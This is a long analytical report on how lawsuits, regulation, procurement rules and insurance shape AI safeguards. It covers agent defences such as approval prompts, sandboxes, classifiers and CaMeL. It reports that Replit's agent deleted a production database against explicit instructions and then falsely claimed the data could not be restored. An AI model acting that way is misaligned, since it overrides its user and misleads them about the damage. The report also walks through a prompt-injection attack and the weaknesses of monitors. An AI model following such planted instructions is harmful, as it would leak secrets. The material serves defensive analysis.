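Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for weeks. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. Blocking is harder to get right there, since abruptly ending a conversation could leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations.

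OpenAI argued in its defence, filed in November, that ChatGPT had not caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it.

The parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 let a parent link their account to a teenager's, restrict some features and receive an alert if the teenager appears to be planning self-harm. They work only if a parent sets them up. In January 2026, OpenAI began introducing age prediction, which doesn't depend on parents. It estimates from behaviour whether an account belongs to a minor and, if so, applies stricter rules. OpenAI said it would treat users as minors when in doubt, so it accepted wrongly restricting more adults in order to miss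 fewer teenagers.

A later case suggests these protections had gaps. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), his family's lawsuit alleges that he had been telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts since late March, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. His father said the family had thought he was safe and "were not worried", and parents who see no danger have little reason to switch on parental controls.

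### The courts in 2026

In Garcia's case, the defendants argued that the chatbot was a service whose output was protected speech. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports that Judge Anne Conway nevertheless allowed most of the claims to proceed. Google and Character.AI's founders also remained defendants, which Tech Justice Law, a group on the plaintiffs' side, considered especially significant for other technology companies.

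Character.AI, its founders and Google then settled before the claims went to trial. The agreement appeared in a court filing on 7 January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of the lawsuits against OpenAI, which allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave users information about self-harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the plaintiffs can rely on strict liability, under which a company may have to pay for a defective design even if it wasn't careless. OpenAI argues that it is a service.

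In a separate case about a murder-suicide, a federal judge ruled in April that a similar case in state court was not a reason to dismiss or pause the claims. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* shows that the ruling was procedural, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI will lose.

The states' suits also target OpenAI's promises. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight attorneys general who sued on 14 October accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety and collecting children's data without proper consent. The suits cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as evidence of a façade of safety. Announcing a safeguard and not adopting it may therefore expose a company to a legal risk that it would have avoided by promising nothing.

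### Liability, regulation or concern for users?

The dates of several announcements are consistent with fear of liability. Character.AI and OpenAI each announced protections on the day a bereaved family sued it. The companies could hardly have designed those protections in a day, so the lawsuits probably influenced the timing of the announcements more than the decision to start the work. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) also thought the timing of Character.AI's ban pointed to legal worries. But Garcia had sued a year earlier, and the company tried milder measures for most of that year.

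Expected regulation better explains why the ban came in October 2025. Federal regulators had begun asking questions the month before, California had just passed its law, and senators had introduced their bill a day before the announcement. Character.AI cited regulators' questions, news reports, and advice from safety experts and parents. Anand denied that the lawsuits had determined the timing and pointed to new research on the long-term effects of chatbots. California's law requires measures such as reminders to take breaks and procedures for handling suicidal thoughts, but still allows minors to chat. Character.AI's ban went further than that law and roughly matched what the senators wanted to require.

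The two pressures also overlap, because California's law lets people sue over violations. Meta's decision in January 2026 to pause teenagers' access to its AI characters is further evidence that the whole industry is under pressure. Diallo (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* that Meta was developing a version for teenagers and did not intend to give up the product.

Concern for users explains some changes that lawsuits and laws do not. OpenAI withdrew its flattering April update and released GPT-5 before the Raines sued, and its head of safety systems was presenting work on vulnerable users to colleagues by June 2025. Bad publicity also had some influence, since users had mocked the update and troubled people had been writing to Altman since March.

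But OpenAI's staff were already debating in 2020, long before these changes, whether the chatbot app Replika, which used the company's models, made vulnerable people dependent. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2021, when OpenAI had no consumer chatbot of its own, it banned developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025, the same month it set out to increase daily users by 5%, it announced plans to lift that ban for adults.

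## Approval prompts, sandboxes and filters in companies that use AI agents

A business that gives an AI agent access to its files, email or databases suffers much of the damage itself if the agent goes wrong. Tsoy's model predicts that such businesses will fairly readily accept the drawbacks of safeguards. In practice, their staff often switch off safeguards that keep interrupting them, and businesses most readily adopt those that let an agent work for longer without stopping.

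Some failures happen without an attacker, since an agent can go further than its user wanted. Others start with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project. An attacker files an ordinary-looking report and adds a note, styled as a system message, telling the agent to open a file of secrets and post the contents as a public reply. A person would see a normal report with an odd footer, but the model receives the report and the note as one continuous text and may follow the note's instructions.

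The table compares four defences.

| Defence | How it works | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A person confirms each risky action | Dozens or hundreds of interruptions a day | People approve almost everything |
| Sandbox | Hard limits on the files and networks the agent can reach | Setup for each new tool, and some work becomes impossible | The agent can still misuse whatever is inside the limits |
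| Classifier | A model checks what the agent reads or does | Some extra computing and delay, and some harmless actions blocked | It misses some dangerous actions |
| Redesign | Untrusted data cannot change the agent's plan | Fewer completed tasks and, in one comparison, about three times the running time | Someone must label correctly which data to trust |

### When approval becomes a formality

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These high rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of prompts if one in 200 were dangerous.

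Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. People may be more careful at work, since the testers weren't working on their own code. Anthropic was also looking for reasons to replace the prompts. But the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, even though the testers had no less at stake by then. Some of that fall could reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

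A user who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned that reading the next one probably won't change their decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people also tend to trust automated systems more than they should. Users object more often when the question seems worth their time. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action, though many of the objections to plans were probably about the quality of the work.

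By June 2026, nearly half the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules approved any Python program, which can do almost anything a direct command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Asking people to write rules in advance may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote blocked fewer unwanted actions than either approval of each action or review by a model. People had explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions that went ahead.

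### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox replaces many approval prompts with fixed limits. For example, the agent can work freely on one project's files but cannot open others or contact unknown websites. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. At that rate, 50 prompts in a session would fall to eight, so a person might still be paying attention when an important one appeared.

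The drawback of sandboxing is that somebody has to configure each new tool, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. The International AI Safety Report also points out that sandboxing doesn't suit agents that must act directly in the world. For example, an agent that answers customers' emails has to be able to send them.

Sandboxes also differ in how much they cover. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the tool's own file editing or its connections to outside services. Running the whole program inside a container or virtual machine restricts those too. Either way, an agent with some network access can leak any data it can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures in which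 data could leave by permitted routes. The company still argues for hard limits rather than relying only on prompts or the model's training.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app when the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. The agent had run destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. Lemkin complained that he had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SaaStr's own account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters.

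The agent then incorrectly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demonstration that contained real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Lemkin had imposed a code freeze only by instructing the agent. Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app, and the agent had direct access to it. Limiting that access would have protected the data even if the agent ignored every instruction. A filter for prompt injection would not have helped, because no attacker was involved.

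Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced three changes: separate databases for development and live use, better tools for undoing changes, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing the code. Replit had already begun to introduce the separate databases when Masad responded publicly. They came first to new apps as a beta, according to *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, Plushcap's summary of the company's announcement.

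According to Replit's documentation, the agent can no longer modify the production database. Replit previously had no such safeguard and now makes it mandatory, with little sign that customers objected. It gives them something they want without making the agent less capable during development. Some risk remains because publishing an app applies the agent's changes to the database's structure, including deleted columns and tables, to the live version. Publishing is therefore another approval prompt that users may click without checking.

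### Classifiers that replace the prompts

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses a classifier for most approvals. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, partly to avoid delay. For riskier actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reviews anything it flagged with slower reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This makes it harder for instructions hidden in that material, or the agent's own justifications, to influence the decision.

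Anthropic accepted missing more dangerous actions in order to block far fewer harmless ones. On 10,000 real actions from its own staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

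Anthropic acknowledged that someone who checks every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode, but its later experiment suggests that few people check that carefully. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, including 800 that they had approved, while the testers caught only six that it missed. But the commands in this experiment were clearly dangerous, and an outside test summarised in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* found far more misses in deliberately ambiguous situations.

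The classifier adds a small amount of computing, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says it may also add a small delay but gives no figure. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing and made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. Large organisations still had to switch it on, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. Among its business customers, users of auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, but the most productive developers may have been the quickest to adopt it, so this doesn't show how much the mode itself helped. Like Chrome's site isolation, auto mode became easier to accept because it replaced something more burdensome.

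Auto mode's benefit against prompt injection is less clear. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without extra safeguards, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. A comparable reviewer helped OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more, cutting successful attacks from 19% to 5.8%. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, which makes a direct comparison between the two companies less reliable.

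Some other filters make agents much less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a filter for hidden instructions, with the small model GPT-4o-mini. The filter cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 65% to 30% on GitHub tasks and from 40% to 5% on everyday tasks, but raised it slightly on shopping tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a detector cut GPT-4o's completion of legitimate tasks during attacks from 61% to 32%. Repeating the user's request to the model raised completion to 70%. Some failures are due to the test itself, because some attacks overwrite information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill it has to pay.

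### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, tries to keep an agent's plan safe even when nobody recognises an attack, whereas a classifier has to recognise the attack to stop it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to Alice. One model writes a program for the whole task before any email is opened. When the program runs, a second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. An instruction hidden in an email can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step or change the recipient.

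This works less well when the next step depends on what the agent finds, such as when a user asks it to do everything on a list in an email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and similar defences reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance, because they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design by having the planner write out branches for what might appear on the screen. This version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a fake button to steer the agent down the wrong branch.

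*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) tested that version and the paper's own system on 400 website tasks with newer models. The paper's system writes a new short program at each step and hides untrusted parts of the page from the planner. The table gives averages per task.

| System | Tasks completed | Tokens used | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.1% | 375,000 | 141 seconds |
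| CaMeL for computer use | 13.2% | 182,000 | 408 seconds |
| Secure-CUA | 53.6% | 414,000 | 426 seconds |

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes, and providers usually charge by them. CaMeL fails so often that it uses about 1.4 million tokens for each completed task, twice as many as the undefended agent, although it appears to save tokens when failures are ignored. Secure-CUA nearly eliminates the loss of performance but still takes three times as long. Its developers wrote the rules for what to trust by hand for each website, and the protection depends on those rules being right. They measured task completion without any attacks.

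Better models reduce the loss too. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and checks the labels before each action. In tests, FIDES stopped every genuine attack, while 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, completion of banking tasks fell from 99% to 53%. Some of this loss was intended, because many of the tasks involved following instructions in an untrusted file. But the model also handled the data that FIDES hid from it clumsily. With the checks switched off to isolate this problem, average task completion was 24 percentage points lower than an ordinary agent's with GPT-4o, and 6 points lower with the stronger model o1.

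Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft think comparisons like these exaggerate how much a redesign hurts performance. An ordinary agent scores well partly because it is tested as if a person would approve everything it does. With labels, the system needs approval only for actions that break a rule. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. Even a basic version needed up to a third fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks. Reducing approvals matters because people pay less attention the more often they have to decide.

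Companies have so far put parts of this design into products. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that can veto each action Chrome's agent proposes. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, an arrangement partly inspired by CaMeL. The model that plans the actions still reads the page, so Google isolated only the checker. Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use, asks the user to approve purchases, and runs an injection detector alongside the planner to reduce waiting. Google Cloud describes the same checker as part of its protection for business customers.

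Microsoft came closer to the full design in May 2026, when it added FIDES to its toolkit for building agents as an experimental feature that developers must switch on. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub's command-line coding assistant, also off by default. The toolkit treats unlabelled data sources as trusted. A stricter default would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until developers had labelled every source.

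### What businesses actually run

Surveys suggest that many businesses closely limit how much agents do on their own, but there is less survey data on which controls they have enabled. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, who surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 cases in detail. In 68% of cases, agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Reliability was the developers' main problem, so many of these limits were probably meant more to contain ordinary mistakes than to stop attacks. The figure may also be out of date, since newer agents can work for hours.

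Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners in 2026, more than half of them in Sweden or Brazil. About half set limits for their agents in advance, and 31% reviewed the work step by step. A quarter said their attention was limited or declining. Respondents described their own habits, so the survey doesn't measure what share of companies enforces any of these safeguards.

A company can require people to approve an agent's actions while its developers routinely switch the prompts off. Anthropic's usage records are better evidence of this than survey answers, although they cover one product and Anthropic sells the alternative to prompts. Its customer stories deserve more scepticism because Anthropic chose which ones to publish, but two of them illustrate the difference between a policy and a control. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading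 its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. Garner Health used central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so the safeguard no longer depended on each person remembering to turn it on.

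## Government purchasing rules and insurance

Gusto and Garner Health chose their own safeguards for coding agents. A large customer can also require safeguards in its contracts, and an insurer can refuse to cover a business that lacks them. If such requirements were common, suppliers could recover the cost of a safeguard through extra sales, and deployers through lower premiums.

The effect on a supplier's safety practices depends on what the contract or insurance policy requires. Some rules require a working safeguard, such as testing before use, while others require only documents describing what the supplier does. A few discourage safeguards by forbidding suppliers to restrict how customers use a model, or by punishing suppliers that try. The US government has tried all three approaches since 2025.

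### The White House memoranda

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules that federal agencies follow when they use and buy AI. On 3 April 2025 it issued two memoranda. In the one on use, OMB told agencies to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect the public. These practices include testing before deployment, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Testing is a real safeguard and takes time, but the agency is responsible for it. It affects a supplier only if the agency needs help with the tests or rejects a system that fails them.

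OMB's memorandum on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers topics such as performance monitoring, intellectual property and the risk of depending on one supplier, according to the summary in Digital Government Hub's *Example Automation + AI Policies, Standards + Guidance*. These terms mostly protect the government as a customer, which is what Tsoy's model would predict.

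The rules on "unbiased" AI began with an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned it into purchasing rules that December. The order has two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a language model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

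A supplier doesn't have to pass a test of either principle. It has to provide four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles, for which a general email inbox is enough

Large AI companies already publish most of this. An agency can ask for more if it thinks it needs to, including the model's standing instructions, results of political bias tests, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. A supplier might have to describe a filter that blocks questions about weapons, but the memorandum does not require it to have one.

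Agencies are supposed to make these paperwork requirements a condition of payment, and they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a breach. The Department of Energy (2026) applied the memorandum to its own purchases in a May letter. But the rules do not apply to national security systems or to models acquired under a free open-source licence, and they expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

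### From a ban on refusals to a duty to report

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, spent most of 2026 writing a standard contract clause for AI. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let agencies use a supplier's system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing "to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The draft would not have required the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights.

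That exception would have strongly affected which safeguards survived. A model could have kept the refusals it learned in training, because removing them means changing the weights. But a supplier can switch off a classifier without changing the weights, so a government laboratory with a lawful reason to ask about toxins could have argued that the supplier had to switch it off. The same draft required suppliers to report any change that weakened guardrails, so GSA was not opposed to them in general.

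After industry objected, GSA narrowed the draft in June. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new version limited the government's use of a model to the purposes of each contract and the model's commercially available features. This would seem to let providers keep their ordinary filters. GSA also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models, and promised not to make suppliers reveal trade secrets.

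The final version of GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. It does not cover tools that a contractor uses only internally. The table shows a supplier's main duties and the government's main powers, as described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

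| Term | Standard or deadline | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity in factual answers | Reasonable efforts | A loosely defined safeguard |
| Report a material change that weakens guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance | Seven calendar days | Documents |
| Report a material violation of the clause | 72 hours | Documents |
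| Vet subcontractors, and keep records and signed statements to prove it | Best efforts | Documents |
| Supply documentation and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI" principles | On request | Documents |
| Let the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors | When the government chooses | An outside check |
| Stop providing the model if the government suspends its use | At any time | A penalty, for any reason |

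The right to run tests is probably the most useful of these terms for safety. An agency can put questions to a language model and read the answers, so it doesn't have to rely on the supplier's word, as it did with the signed security forms that the White House abandoned in January. But suppliers don't know what score they need, and under the March draft the government could keep its tests secret.

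The final version removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles", the vaguest of the earlier requirements, from most of the clause. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, said the change reflected how unworkable the requirement was. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) also quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who worried that officials could reject a supplier over "unsolicited ideological content" when no one knows what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left some room for political pressure, though less than the drafts.

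The financial penalties would usually cost a supplier less than losing the sale. If an agency ends a contract because of a supplier's failure, the supplier owes at most 25% of the value of the affected order towards the cost of removing the system. The government can now suspend a model without first finding a problem, so an agency that dislikes a supplier's restrictions doesn't need a clause that forbids them.

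### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government punished a supplier's restrictions most severely in military purchasing. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

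In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the government also told every other federal agency to stop using the company's technology. GSA published its draft ban on refusals in March as well.

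Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. If the Pentagon really had no interest in these uses, the two bans would have limited it little in practice. The main disagreement was over who should decide. This matters because laws can change, and government lawyers may read "mass surveillance" more narrowly than Anthropic does.

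The government's stronger argument was that a company able to alter its model, or to enforce its own rules on how customers use it, might interfere with something the military depends on. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk. However, any company that updates its own model has this ability, including one that has agreed to "any lawful use". Anthropic differed from its rivals mainly because it had said openly which uses it would refuse.

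Two courts reached opposite results because the government had made two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The remaining designation was enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems despite Anthropic's victory in California.

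On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that a contractor is hostile. It also argues that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions, including the one in California. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warned that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

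The complaint about notice seems fairly strong, because the department allowed up to six months for removal even though the appeals court treated the exclusion as an urgent national security measure. The government could answer that software built into many systems takes time to replace, however dangerous it is.

Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case. The court had not yet announced a decision on the petition. The prediction was based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed smaller panels that had sided with the executive branch. Three cases are few to base a forecast on, and the full court could rehear the case without overturning the panel's ruling.

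The day after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's wording, its largest competitor, OpenAI, announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified network. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, and said the contract also reflected its own objections to domestic mass surveillance and to weapons without human responsibility. The two companies' stated limits were similar, but OpenAI's largely followed existing law and Pentagon policy, while Anthropic wanted bans that would apply even to lawful uses.

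Anthropic therefore gave up military contracts and, at least for a time, other federal contracts to keep two restrictions that required no computing and didn't affect other customers. This is among the clearest cases of an AI company accepting a commercial loss for a restriction on harmful use, because the Pentagon had given Anthropic a deadline and the company could expect some kind of retaliation. The size of the loss is less clear. Anthropic's total revenue kept growing very fast after March, so the loss can't have been crippling, but total revenue doesn't show how much federal business went to rivals. The refusal may also have won Anthropic some customers and recruits.

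Other suppliers have more reason to be cautious than they did before March. Even if Anthropic wins, it will have spent most of a year excluded from the Pentagon. The government has also demanded both looser and stricter limits. In March it excluded Claude over restrictions on use, and in June it forced Claude Fable 5 off the market after researchers got past a safeguard. To satisfy both demands, a company would build strong filters against outsiders and remove its limits on the government.

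### Certificates for private buyers

Private buyers rarely have the staff to test a model, so they may ask for a certificate from an outside auditor. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check that the organisation has an AI policy, has made people responsible for it, assesses risks and their possible effects on others, and corrects problems it finds. The standard sets no minimum score for models. A company that runs classifiers and one that doesn't could both be certified, provided that each had assessed its risks and could justify its decision.

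AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, comes closer to requiring a working safeguard. It was developed by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance. Auditors review a company's policies, and testers try to jailbreak its agent, extract private data from it or make it produce false or harmful answers. A company whose agent does badly has to fix more than its documents. Most of these failures would embarrass the business that deployed the agent or expose it to a lawsuit, so a sensible deployer would want protection from them even without the standard.

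A certificate on a supplier's website is weak evidence that customers insist on it, because the supplier may only hope that it will help sales. Most private contracts are confidential, but public ones are easier to check. OMB's December memorandum does not call for either certificate, and GSA's March draft referred instead to documentation in line with a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency. The private customers with the best-documented influence on an AI provider were the banks and other large businesses in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, and they wanted control over their data rather than a less harmful model.

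### Insurers retreat from AI

Insurers could in principle do more than any single customer to get firms to adopt AI safety techniques, because almost every business needs liability cover. Cyber insurers used that influence to encourage two-step login, but many insurers have so far preferred to exclude AI risks from their policies.

Older policies usually did not mention AI, so a business could reasonably hope that they covered it. The industry calls this "silent AI". In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text or images. By July, insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions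 were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to others, and professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a company's work.

The change is still uneven. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market with no clear standard, where most insurers still said nothing about AI and claims could end in dispute. Some British insurers have begun to state explicitly that they cover AI, while American ones still focus on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and asked for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle had a commercial reason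 to object, since brokers earn money by placing cover, but his point about confusion is hard to dispute.

Excluding AI from insurance policies could strengthen the case for safeguards. In an invented example, a company's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim, an expected loss of $20,000. A safeguard costing $6,000 a year would halve that loss, saving $10,000. If the company's policy covers AI without mentioning it (silent cover) and the insurer never asks about AI, the company pays for the safeguard but the insurer keeps the saving, so the company has little reason to buy it. If the insurer can check the safeguard, it can cut the premium by between $6,000 and $10,000, and both gain. If the insurer excludes AI, the company bears the loss itself and should also buy the safeguard.

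This only works if the company knows about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies risk data to insurers, thinks that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that many businesses have lost cover without realising it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Those businesses have no premium discount to gain and don't see the risk they are running. If something goes wrong, they may also be unable to pay the people they harm.

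Insurers have practical reasons to exclude AI from coverage before trying to make it safer. Two-step login was easy to ask about and blocked a very common kind of attack, but according to Kenneally, standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally sells an alternative and so has a reason to stress that figure, but it's plausible, since a strong login doesn't stop an authorised agent from deleting a database. Insurers also fear many claims at once. A fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week, whereas fires at different shops are mostly independent.

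A few insurers test AI systems before covering them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover to the AIUC-1 tests. Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. The policy rewards steady performance, which is not quite the same as safety. If a deployer later added a filter that made its chatbot less accurate, the result could look like the deterioration the policy covers.

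To offer a fair discount for a safeguard, an insurer needs to know how many claims it prevents. Kenneally's company exists because underwriters lack much of the evidence they need to price AI risk. Until they have it, a discount would reflect marketing more than the safeguard's measured value.

### Does any of these rules require a less capable model?

None of the purchasing rules, certificates or insurance policies described here requires a supplier to use a method that makes its model less capable, but some take time or money to meet. Agencies have to test high-impact systems before using them, and suppliers have to vet subcontractors and protect government data. The requirement that models indicate when they might be wrong may make some answers less satisfying to read, but it makes the product better.

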